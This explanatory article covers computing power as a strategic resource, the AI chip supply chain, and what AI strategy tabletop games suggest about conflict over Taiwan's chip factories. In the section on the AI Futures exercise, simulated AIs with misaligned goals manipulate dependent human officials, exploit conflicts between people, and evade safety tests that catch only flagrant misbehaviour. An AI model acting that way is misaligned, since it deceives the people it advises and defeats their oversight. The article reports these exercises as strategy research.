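# Computing power as a contested resource in AI strategy games and geopolitical conflict

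## Computing power, the chip supply chain and strategy games

Computing power, or compute, is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, and it is the largest expense of the companies that develop AI. Governments subsidise the production of these chips and restrict their sale. In strategy games about advanced AI, people take the roles of governments and companies and decide, turn by turn, what to do as the technology improves. The players often compete for compute, and in some games the competition leads to an attack on Taiwan, the source of most of the world's advanced chips.

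Skilled people build AI systems from algorithms, data and computing power, or compute. Compute has drawn particular attention because adding more of it has reliably made models better. Researchers have fitted curves, known as scaling laws, which show a model's error falling smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, caution that the curves are a less reliable guide to success at any particular task. Developers have followed them anyway, and the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Chips improve far more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Developers make up most of the difference by buying more chips.

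### Operations, chips and megawatts

The smallest unit of compute is the operation, a single multiplication or addition. It is usually called a FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store the numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a finished job, such as training one model, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest training total in Our World in Data's dataset, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, though about half of the notable models there have no figure. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 30,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips, with no time lost, would need about 109 days.

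Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* states totals in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip in widest use in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips and their total computing power can grow at different rates, even over a few months. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that the number of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's supply partner, rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

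H100-equivalents have their own weakness because they are based on specifications, while real performance also depends on memory and how fast chips exchange data. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, with its raw compute, which grew only 2.6-fold.

Electrical power is the third common measure. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre needs roughly twice what its chips draw, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. Companies sometimes disclose power when they disclose nothing else. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a nine- or tenfold rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a 17-fold rise in computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt.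 The choice of unit can also change which data centre ranks first. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest by power of those Epoch AI lists, at 1,037 megawatts against 946 for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing power, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents against 818,000 for New Carlisle.

### Training a model and running it

Training gives a model its abilities. Computers pass vast amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. This takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power each time. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular product needs many copies to answer all its requests at once.

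Sastry and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, based on estimates from large cloud and chip companies. Those estimates included uses such as web search and voice recognition. The balance is different at a company that builds leading models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used more compute for research than for inference in 2024, and divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A shortage of chips would therefore force such a company to test fewer ideas for its next model and run fewer copies of its current one.

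### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts with a designer, the best known of which is Nvidia. Its engineers decide what the chip should do, describe the circuits in an abstract model, and use specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. The design also has to suit one particular manufacturing process, so the designer cannot simply send the same files to another factory.

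Nvidia sends its files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips in factories called fabs, most of them in Taiwan. The layout first becomes a set of photomasks, which work rather like stencils. The fab coats a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a photomask's pattern onto it in ultraviolet light. Machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds them.

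Lithography only marks the pattern. Other machines then etch away the exposed material, implant substances that change how the silicon conducts, and lay down the metal that connects the transistors. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, over hundreds of steps, and a defect at any step can ruin a chip.

The processor also needs memory to hold the data it works on. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked chips, is the most expensive component of the finished product. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC. After the wafer is cut and the chips are tested, TSMC mounts each working processor beside its memory on a connecting layer of silicon, a stage called advanced packaging.

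The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* names Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle as the leading American owners of AI chips, with Google first. Companies often use chips that belong to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent the rest.

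Several of these stages are chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to others. Chokepoints also limit everyone's growth, because output rises only as fast as the slowest stage. Epoch AI judged that memory was perhaps the slowest stage in late 2025, so more fabs alone would not have produced many more AI chips. China's Huawei has its Ascend AI chips made through a separate supply chain because American export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, restricted its access to TSMC.

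### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is the compute already installed in data centres, and the flow is the new compute that arrives in a given period. A country with a large stock and no flow keeps what it has while others overtake it, and one with a small stock and a fast flow may be weak for only a year or two.

Deliveries of AI chips have lately grown so fast that most of the installed computing power is new. Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this rate had always held and no chip had ever left service, the share of installed computing power delivered in the last *n* years would be 1 − 2.5⁻ⁿ, or 60% for one year and 84% for two. If deliveries stopped tomorrow, the installed chips would keep working, and whoever was ahead would at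 first stay ahead. But after a year the world would have only two fifths of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

Old chips also lose their value for the most demanding work, such as training frontier models (the most capable of their day). Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Many of these chips remain useful for running models after that. Estimates of the stock also count chips slightly early, usually on delivery, though a data centre may take some time to bring them online.

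### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Compute governance means using access to computing power, or information about it, to steer how people develop and use AI. Sastry and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that few suppliers make it. They rated the other inputs to AI on the same four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
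|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and each of the "highs" has limits.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they are industrial sites that need permits, cooling and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will need enough power to serve the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that a public database built from satellite images and permits covered only about 46% of the world's deployed AI compute in early December 2026, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%, partly because the database deliberately concentrates on large and recent sites. A government with spy satellites would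 presumably find more. But images of a building don't show what the computers inside are doing, and an inspector needs the owner's help to find out.

A resource is excludable if one party can keep another from using it. A chip running one company's work cannot run another's at the same time, and whoever holds it can disconnect it. A published algorithm, by contrast, is easy to copy, and the United States government failed when it tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. Exclusion from chips is still imperfect, because someone who cannot buy them may be able to rent them from a cloud company in another country.

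Counting chips and looking up their specifications is much easier than measuring the talent of a research team, but inferring capability from the count is less certain. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so a limit set as a number of operations corresponds to greater capability over time unless someone revises it.

The small number of suppliers strengthens the other three properties, because a government that wants to track or withhold chips has to deal with only a few companies. New suppliers cannot easily enter the market, since the extreme ultraviolet machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues accept that the supply chain could change. They also admit that focusing on deep learning, a branch of AI which uses a lot of compute, biases their analysis towards concluding that compute is important.

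IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* likens compute to oil and steel capacity in earlier periods because it is scarce, concentrated and useful to both armies and economies. It also acknowledges two objections. One is that compute is only one input among many, no more important than talent or data. The other is that compute is an abundant commodity that governments cannot control as AI becomes more efficient. The strategic importance of compute depends largely on how long a chip shortage holds an actor back before better methods make up for it. If that takes a long time, the properties that make compute governable also make it worth fighting over, because a rival can see it, count it and cut it off.

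### How a tabletop exercise works

Armed forces have long used wargames to train officers and explore possible conflicts, and companies and ministries have adopted the method. A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion game in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places it between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players say how they would respond to a situation and why, but their choices usually don't affect what follows. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take over a year to plan. In a tabletop exercise, choices have consequences, but one person can often run the whole game.

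That person is the facilitator, who presents the scenario and decides what the players' actions achieve, which is called adjudication. If the team playing China announces a blockade of Taiwan, the facilitator has to decide whether the blockade holds, how many chips still get out and how badly the American companies suffer. The facilitator may rely on judgement, apply written rules that compare the strength of the two sides, or roll dice, and many games combine all three. Larger games sometimes give the task to a separate group, the white cell, so that players trust the rulings. When rulings depend on judgement, the facilitator's beliefs about chips help determine how the game's world works.

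The designer must also choose how to represent compute, and one option is a numerical score. Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, scores each team on attributes such as military strength and AI research capacity. Compute was originally just one part of research capacity, along with researchers and data, but the designers later gave it its own mechanism at a participant's request. A score shows clearly who is behind, but it can also mislead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a country's total compute matters less than whether it can gather enough for one laboratory to match the leaders.

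With a card, by contrast, a team either holds "advanced chips" or does not, so it can trade the card or lose it to a rival but cannot lose part of it. The designer can also leave compute to discussion, with no token or score. Compute then matters only if somebody brings it up, and the players and the facilitator agree on how severe a shortage is. Intelligence Rising began this way, as a role-play without fixed rules.

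Players may fight over compute because of real-world conditions or because of the game's design. Real chips are scarce and come from few places, and sensible people in the players' roles might well quarrel over them under any rules. But a designer who gives every team a compute score, ties progress to that score and puts most of the supply on one island has already done much to cause the quarrel. Fights caused by real-world conditions should also appear in games with quite different rules and in the conduct of real governments, while fights caused by the design should become rarer when compute has no score and nobody prompts the players to think about it.

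## What 43 games of Intelligence Rising showed about compute

In the game Intelligence Rising, players act out a decade or more of competition to build advanced AI. Three researchers who ran 43 games reported that players fought over compute in most of them. In some recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take TSMC's factories, but the researchers judged that the outcome of a game did not generally depend on Taiwan.

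Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived the game after a 2017 visit to Oxford, where he joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and the game gained written rules in 2019. The designers meant it mainly for teaching, and wanted officials, company staff and students to find dramatic change from AI, and its dangers, more plausible. Because players can attempt almost anything, the designers thought the games might also reveal futures nobody had considered.

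### Teams, powers and dice

There are four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a tax to an invasion, and divides its research capacity among projects. The limit of two actions forces teams to prioritize. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. A team may keep some of its moves secret, but under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of briefing slides for players, at least one of its two actions must be public.

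Each team has a budget and scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence and persuasion) and cyber power (the ability to hack others and resist hacking). Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances must come before others. The final level holds radically transformative AI (RTAI), whose effects would be on the scale of the industrial revolution. RTAI can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the game defines as an agent that pursues goals, or a broad collection of AI services that together can do nearly any task.

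A team wins by developing RTAI safely, or by keeping one of its four scores at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if a team develops RTAI without enough safety measures, or if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected so that players would take rapid progress seriously. They later found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace had been more accurate.

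Much of the rest depends on dice rolls. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and each 5 or 6 is a success. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the first structured version of the game, in which a research project got one die for each unit of "talent" a team assigned to it. The designers deliberately kept talent scarce to explore competition for the inputs to AI research.

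### An illustration: China blockades Taiwan's chip exports

The turn below is hypothetical. It follows the published rules where they exist, but the numbers are invented. In the fourth turn, Alphabet is one project away from RTAI, and that project needs at least two successes.

| Team | First action (public) | Second action | Research dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Blockades Taiwan's chip exports | Secretly hacks Alphabet to see its research | 2 |
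| Tencent | Funds university scholarships | Secretly lends its cyber power to the hack | 4 |
| United States | Offers more visas to AI researchers | Secretly strengthens its cyber defences | 2 |
| Alphabet | Opens a research centre in Europe | Publicly lobbies for lighter regulation | 6 |

The facilitator rolls three dice for the Chinese navy, gets a 6, a 5 and a 2, and rules that the blockade holds. The American players have already committed both their actions, so they cannot send ships until the next turn. Alphabet's data centres still work, but the blockade prevents the company from expanding them as planned, so the facilitator takes away two of its six research dice. Tencent might lose dice too, if it also depends on chips from Taiwan. Global stability drops by a point.

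The blockade cuts Alphabet's chance of rolling at least two successes from 65% with six dice to 41% with four. If the blockade lasted and nothing else changed, Alphabet's average wait for RTAI would rise from about three years to about five. The blockade slows Alphabet without stopping it only because the facilitator took two dice. Had the facilitator taken five, Alphabet could not have succeeded, since one die cannot produce two successes.

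### How the facilitators drew their conclusions

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers almost 200 hours of games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. The study excludes games with a "policy tree", a set of rules about AI policy that the designers introduced in 2023.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating the prominence of eleven themes, including military threats, espionage and competition for research talent. Facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games (40%). They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. For games with neither, they had to rely mainly on memory.

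The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, collected the three facilitators' judgements through a structured elicitation. Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then separately listed what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three then met, sorted their answers into clusters on a virtual whiteboard and agreed on a label for each cluster. The recurring storylines formed twelve clusters.

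Listing answers separately kept the facilitators from echoing one another on the day, but they had been comparing notes for years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. The procedure also produced no counts, so phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few games" convey a shared impression. The published study contains none of the ratings from the forms.

### What happened over compute

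In most games, computing resources became "highly contentious". In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took control of TSMC's factories. This set American and other Western AI companies back significantly, because they could then get chips only from factories outside Taiwan. In some cases it also helped China, which could restart production and add to its own computing power.

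The wording doesn't make clear whether every game in that third ended in an invasion or only some did. The facilitators give a milder example elsewhere in the study. China blockades Taiwan's semiconductor exports, research slows at the American companies, and the United States responds in a way that lowers global stability, but the two sides contain the escalation.

A blockade of Taiwan can deny chips to a rival even if the island's chip factories stand idle. An invasion can do that too, but it adds to China's own compute only if the factories run afterwards. They depend on foreign machines, foreign memory and TSMC's own engineers, so a facilitator who lets production resume quickly makes invasion much more attractive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how often production resumed.

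They concluded, however, that one assumption in their games may have understated how much losing Taiwan would hurt the United States. The games had TSMC's planned production in Arizona starting in 2026 or 2027, but by the time they wrote, they expected it to start in 2028, with far less capacity than the factories in Taiwan.

In 2019 the designers were more interested in talent than in compute, because they had watched leading researchers gather at DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and attract others. Over the following years they came to see compute as a dominant reason why so few companies had so much power over AI's development.

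Chips came up before the game had any structured rules. Avin and colleagues list the hardware supply chain among the topics of the free-form games, and investing in or interfering with AI hardware among the actions players tried. This evidence is useful because no score rewarded those players for focusing on chips, but it is limited because the list includes any topic that arose even once.

### Why an attack on Taiwan seldom decided the game

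According to the label of one of the twelve clusters, Taiwan often comes up but is "not determinative". The facilitators reported that military force often played no major part until late in the game. When it appeared earlier, usually in a dispute over Taiwan or a naval blockade of China, it was important but generally not a "game changer". The theme of another cluster is that disruptions to the compute supply chain tend to slow AI progress rather than stop it, and also cause instability and mistrust.

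China invaded Taiwan for its chips in up to a third of recent games. That figure describes China's motive, while "not determinative" describes how much the invasion affected the outcome. The two findings are mostly compatible, because China can invade for chips and still win or lose the game for some other reason.

Many other factors affected how the games ended. The theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games, and cyber power was often decisive near the end. A team that steals the leader's model gets what the leader's computing produced without owning as many chips. In other games, a last-minute negotiation failed or a signatory broke an agreement. Even a team that reached RTAI typically had to roll a die to find out whether the AI was safe.

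That supply disruptions slow AI without stopping it is no surprise either, since a company that loses its supplier keeps its installed chips.

But the findings are not fully consistent. A significant setback for every Western company and a gain for China could easily decide a close race in which each turn lasts two years. The clusters may describe the whole four years, while the seizures come from the most recent games, in which Taiwan could have become more important. Finding out would require comparing how games ended with and without a seizure, which the study doesn't do. The facilitators' evidence supports the view that competition for compute can lead to an attack on Taiwan, but it is much weaker evidence of who benefits from one.

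### Attacks by the side that was behind

The attacks on Taiwan were part of a wider pattern that the facilitators called "bad losers". In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching RTAI. The attacker was usually a government and a company acting together, either China with Tencent or the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft. In the facilitators' example, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI and launch a joint cyber operation to stop or steal its work. Other conflicts involved troops or autonomous weapons, and a few involved nuclear weapons.

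These were preventive attacks, made because the attackers expected to be weaker later. The facilitators thought the runner-up would probably feel justified in attacking. If RTAI gives its owner a decisive advantage, and no treaty protects the independence of other states, a government that is behind may see the leader's success as a threat to its existence. Either government could reason this way. China was more likely to attack when the race had narrowed to two American companies and both were neglecting safety. The runner-up could slow the leader down by cutting off Taiwan's chips.

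War never improved the outcome of a game. Players lost data centres, researchers and safety research, and had a strong incentive to rush the deployment of RTAI. A conflict over compute could therefore leave the world with less compute and make people more reckless with what remained. A military build-up was sometimes less destabilising than a cyber one, perhaps because everyone could see it coming.

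Running these games made the facilitators considerably more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict. It also made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states. Players generally portrayed China as at least as serious about AI safety as the United States and often as more predictable, since American policy could change abruptly after an election. They portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government, particularly towards the end.

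### Blocs and broken agreements

The Chinese government and company teams effectively played as one. Without being told to, they spent most turns at the same table, planning their actions together. American companies usually sided with Washington too, but they often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and they deceived their government much more often.

China often nationalised its company late in the game, while the United States more often formed a partnership in which the company kept the final say over deploying RTAI. The facilitators contributed to this difference by making American attempts at nationalisation pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. Once governments and companies have formed blocs, a chip shortage at one company also weakens its government, so the rival government has a reason to cause one.

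Players agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly in only a few games. After such an agreement, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or defect. The more effort players had put into verification, the harder it was to defect. At least one team usually defected anyway, and it tended to have a lot of research capacity. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret.

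As described, this rule treats verification as a general amount of effort. It does not distinguish between counting chips, inspecting data centres and trusting a company's word, so the games can't show whether compute would make a real treaty easier to enforce. They suggest that agreements are worth attempting, because good endings almost always required coordination, and pausing before the final level to check that the technology was safe often improved the result. But no team ready to deploy RTAI ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game.

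### How many games make a third

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not define "the most recent games", so it is unclear how many games "a third" represents. Their list includes four games from 2024, all of which Fox ran alone, and fifteen from the start of 2023 onwards. A third could therefore mean about one game or about five. Even if the games were a random sample, which they were not, five out of fifteen would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from roughly 15% to 58%.

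Compute is also hard to separate from the other things players wanted, because in most games it was only part of the score for research capacity. The facilitators' examples of teams pursuing "AI talent" include Tencent funding scholarships and China investing in semiconductor manufacturing. A facilitator would have heard which of these the players cared about, but the score would not have shown it.

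Gruetzemacher and colleagues also do not say when they added the separate compute mechanism that a participant had requested, or how many games used it. If China's seizures of TSMC became common only after it was added, the new rule might have encouraged them. If they were already common, the rule would look more like a response to what players were doing. The participant's request is some evidence for the second explanation, but it was only one request. The players were also changing. The facilitators noticed that later participants arrived knowing more about AI risk, and these people probably also knew more about Taiwan's place in the chip supply.

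The players were an unusual group. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI, and most other groups heard about the game by word of mouth. Of the 35 games with a listed location, 21 were in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and none in China or Taiwan. Knowledgeable players make more realistic moves in some respects, but they may also attack TSMC because they have read that it is the obvious target.

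The facilitators found that their mostly American and European players were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, and doubted that confidence in a role meant accuracy. China invaded Taiwan in a third of the games, which is thus evidence of what these players thought a Chinese government would do. Chinese officials might describe their country's interests quite differently, including the losses from a war and the value of trade.

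Neither Taiwan nor TSMC had a team. The designers had tried a wider range of roles in the free-form games and found that actors without advanced AI research, or the power to regulate it, had few options and little effect on the outcome. Leaving Taiwan and TSMC out may be reasonable in a four-hour game about AI companies, but it is a more serious omission when the question is what happens to the chip factories, because the facilitator then has to decide whether Taiwan resists and whether TSMC's engineers keep working. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the study, and they admit that they pushed its stories in particular directions, a problem in many games of this kind.

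### The unpublished evaluation and later games

The designers also surveyed players before and after each game and observed them during play, according to CSER, which promised academic publications "shortly". The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has run the game since 2022. In June 2024, its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) listed a paper in preparation on how the game affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still called this research forthcoming in 2025, and it does not appear to have been published since. It would help show what players learn from the game, but not whether they play China realistically.

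The later accounts described here contain no new figures on compute or Taiwan, so the published evidence from Intelligence Rising still ends in July 2024. By April 2024 Technology Strategy Roleplay counted about 50 games. It had also run two larger "high-stakes" games with an AI consultancy, had planned another for July 2024 and hoped that a publication would follow by the end of that year. By March 2025 players could play as OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, which matches what the facilitators had seen in earlier games. In June 2026 the charity presented a different game, Science 2030, with Google DeepMind and a British government research agency. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes it as a simulation of the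 next five years of AI for science.

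## Exercises that simulate the approach to human-level AI

A game of Intelligence Rising covers a decade or more. Two other sets of exercises begin much later, when AGI is months away or a company says it has just built AGI. In the AI Futures exercise, according to one participant, compute did much to determine which governments could bargain and which AI systems mattered. In the Day After AGI exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, officials and analysts paid more attention to money, electricity, data and the reliability of their information than to compute. The published takeaways do not list chips among the main issues.

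### Two proposals for a pause

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, has a tabletop exercise about the last months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Players represent governments, the leading AI companies and people who work on AI safety. Another player represents the AI systems and draws their goals at random. These may be the goals their developers intended, quite different ones, or a mixture.

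One participant has published a short account of two games. It leaves out who else took part in the second game and which role the participant played, because the group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what happened at a meeting but not who was there. One person's report of two games is weak evidence of how the exercise usually goes, but it is useful mainly for its explanation of why compute mattered.

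The first game resembled a scenario called "Plan A", in which the American government is more competent and much more worried about AI than the participant expects the real one to be. The government led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the human players won easily.

In the second game, "Optimal China", the competent and worried government was China's. It considered human extinction and American dominance through AI equally unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to. China failed to secure a pause, and the AIs won easily.

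The participant attributes the difference to America's advantage in compute and its international influence. Without a deal, the United States could expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. It therefore gives up a probable victory when it proposes a pause, and China will accept almost any terms that guarantee it a share of the benefits. China has nothing comparable to offer in a proposal of its own. It could be ahead on safety, put all its resources into closing the compute gap and still be in a difficult position if the American government and the leading company didn't care about the risk. Even economic partners such as Brazil refused to support China's counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

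This reasoning depends on how the leader sees the race. An American government that expected to lose control of its AI would have little to gain from winning, and might welcome a pause whoever proposed it. The American government was worried about this in "Plan A" but not in "Optimal China", so the games differ in the leader's beliefs as well as in who made the offer. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of China's weakness came from compute. A better test would give a worried China as many chips as an unworried United States.

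One person involved in the exercise thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early. China had little time, since the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. A new fab takes years to build, so a country that starts such a game with too little compute can do little to get more by ordinary means. Its remaining option is to reduce the other side's compute, as China's players in Intelligence Rising did when they attacked Taiwan.

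The exercise also made the AIs very persuasive, an advantage that depended little on chips. Everyone important came to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. The American companies' safety tests did not detect the danger because they mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs avoided. The participant was unsure whether real systems would be so persuasive.

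### Missile strikes on data centres

At one point in the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan even more important because its monthly chip output, though unchanged, was now larger relative to the compute that remained. For example, if a month's production had previously added 5% to the world's stock of compute, it would add 12.5% after missiles destroyed three fifths of that stock.

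An attack on data centres can therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan. A government that bombs a rival's data centres to gain time may find that the rival can recover quickly as long as it still receives new chips, so the chip factories become the next target. The participant doesn't report whether the players attacked the factories.

The same shift could happen without missiles. The participant's example is a much more efficient kind of AI that needs a new type of chip. The old chips would still work but be far less useful, and whoever controlled production of the new type would have a large advantage over the owners of existing data centres.

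### AI factions and their share of the world's compute

Compute also determined how many copies of an AI could run. The copies in OpenAI's data centres worked together towards the company's goals and had nearly identical system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model). They made up about 20% of the world's AIs at the start of the game and slightly more than half at one point.

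One reader of the account expected real AIs to be far more divided, with thousands or millions pursuing separate goals, because the same model behaves differently under different instructions. Someone involved in the exercise replied that the game included many small factions, but the five largest controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. In their view, this made it reasonable to treat the world as having one to four AI factions that mattered. The smaller factions could cause trouble or warn the public. The public also had access to the most advanced AIs for part of the game, but this hardly changed the outcome.

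A game is realistic if it gives most of the compute to a few companies. If it also assumes that a faction's power grows with the number of AI copies it can run, it will naturally produce struggles over data centres. One such struggle took place inside an American company and involved neither Taiwan nor China. During a fight for power there, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt.

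A reader has asked the AI Futures Project to publish the rules of the exercise. They would make it easier to tell which of these events the players chose and which the rules made likely.

### China's compute in the AI 2027 scenario

The group's best-known work is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it as close to the most likely course of events, though their median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. The scenario's compute figures come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow tenfold, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

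In this forecast China's share of the world's AI compute stays at about 12 or 13%, but much more of it goes towards developing AGI. Dean estimates that Chinese developers were using only 2 or 3% of the world's AI compute for this at the end of 2024. By the end of 2027, 90% of China's compute goes to AGI, increasingly within one national effort, which then has about 12% of the world total. The leading American company, which Dean assumes is OpenAI, has 20%. China would thus have three fifths as much compute as its strongest competitor, although American companies together would have several times more.

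China keeps its share despite American export controls because Dean assumed that enforcement would stay poor and large-scale smuggling would continue. Chinese factories would also produce AI chips in large quantities, though these would be about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. Dean also counted about half of the computing power in the "rest of the world" category as Chinese, since much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore and Chinese companies probably used it there or smuggled the chips home.

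The estimate of China's share has held up reasonably well. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that builds on the AI Futures Project's work, reports that the project assumed 11% for China and 87% for the United States in 2026. It notes that Epoch AI's data on chip owners recently put China at 11.5%. But that figure is a share of electrical power, and less efficient chips use more power for the same work, so China's share of computing power is probably somewhat lower.

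Dean's forecast of chip production assumes no interruption in Taiwan. It has TSMC, which holds about 90% of its market, continuing to expand, with growth limited by how quickly TSMC and the memory makers can add advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The assumption matters a great deal because 60 million of the forecast's 100 million H100-equivalents are made during 2027. If TSMC stopped production at the start of that year, the world would end it with less than half the projected compute.

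Several people have criticised the group for this online. One wanted the forecast revised to include the possibility that China cuts the United States off from Taiwan's chips and ends up with about as much compute as the United States. Another considered the loss of Taiwan likely and relevant unless AI improved extremely fast and abruptly. That exception is relevant to AI 2027, where the most dramatic progress takes place within a few months. If AI systems can improve their own software that quickly, the chips already installed may be enough, making new deliveries much less important.

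The critics are right that the scenario gives too little weight to a war, but a war would not necessarily give China as much computing power as the United States. On these assumptions, China would have begun 2027 with about 5 million H100-equivalents and the United States with roughly 35 million. A blockade would not change either stock. To catch up within a year, China would have to capture TSMC's factories and run them, increase its own production enormously, or destroy American data centres. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that a war could also end trade between the two countries and damage both power grids, which would delay AI development on both sides.

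### A two-hour meeting of the National Security Council

The Day After AGI exercises present similar crises from the viewpoint of officials inside the American government. They are meant to find out what those officials would need to know and have ready, and they have no winners or losers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which RAND adapted from its older "Day After" exercises.

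In RAND's exercises, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like the present one. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs and recommend what the President should do. In the second turn, they learn how the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and reconsider. Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts compare notes from several runs of the same scenario and list the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wanted and the plans they wished had already been written.

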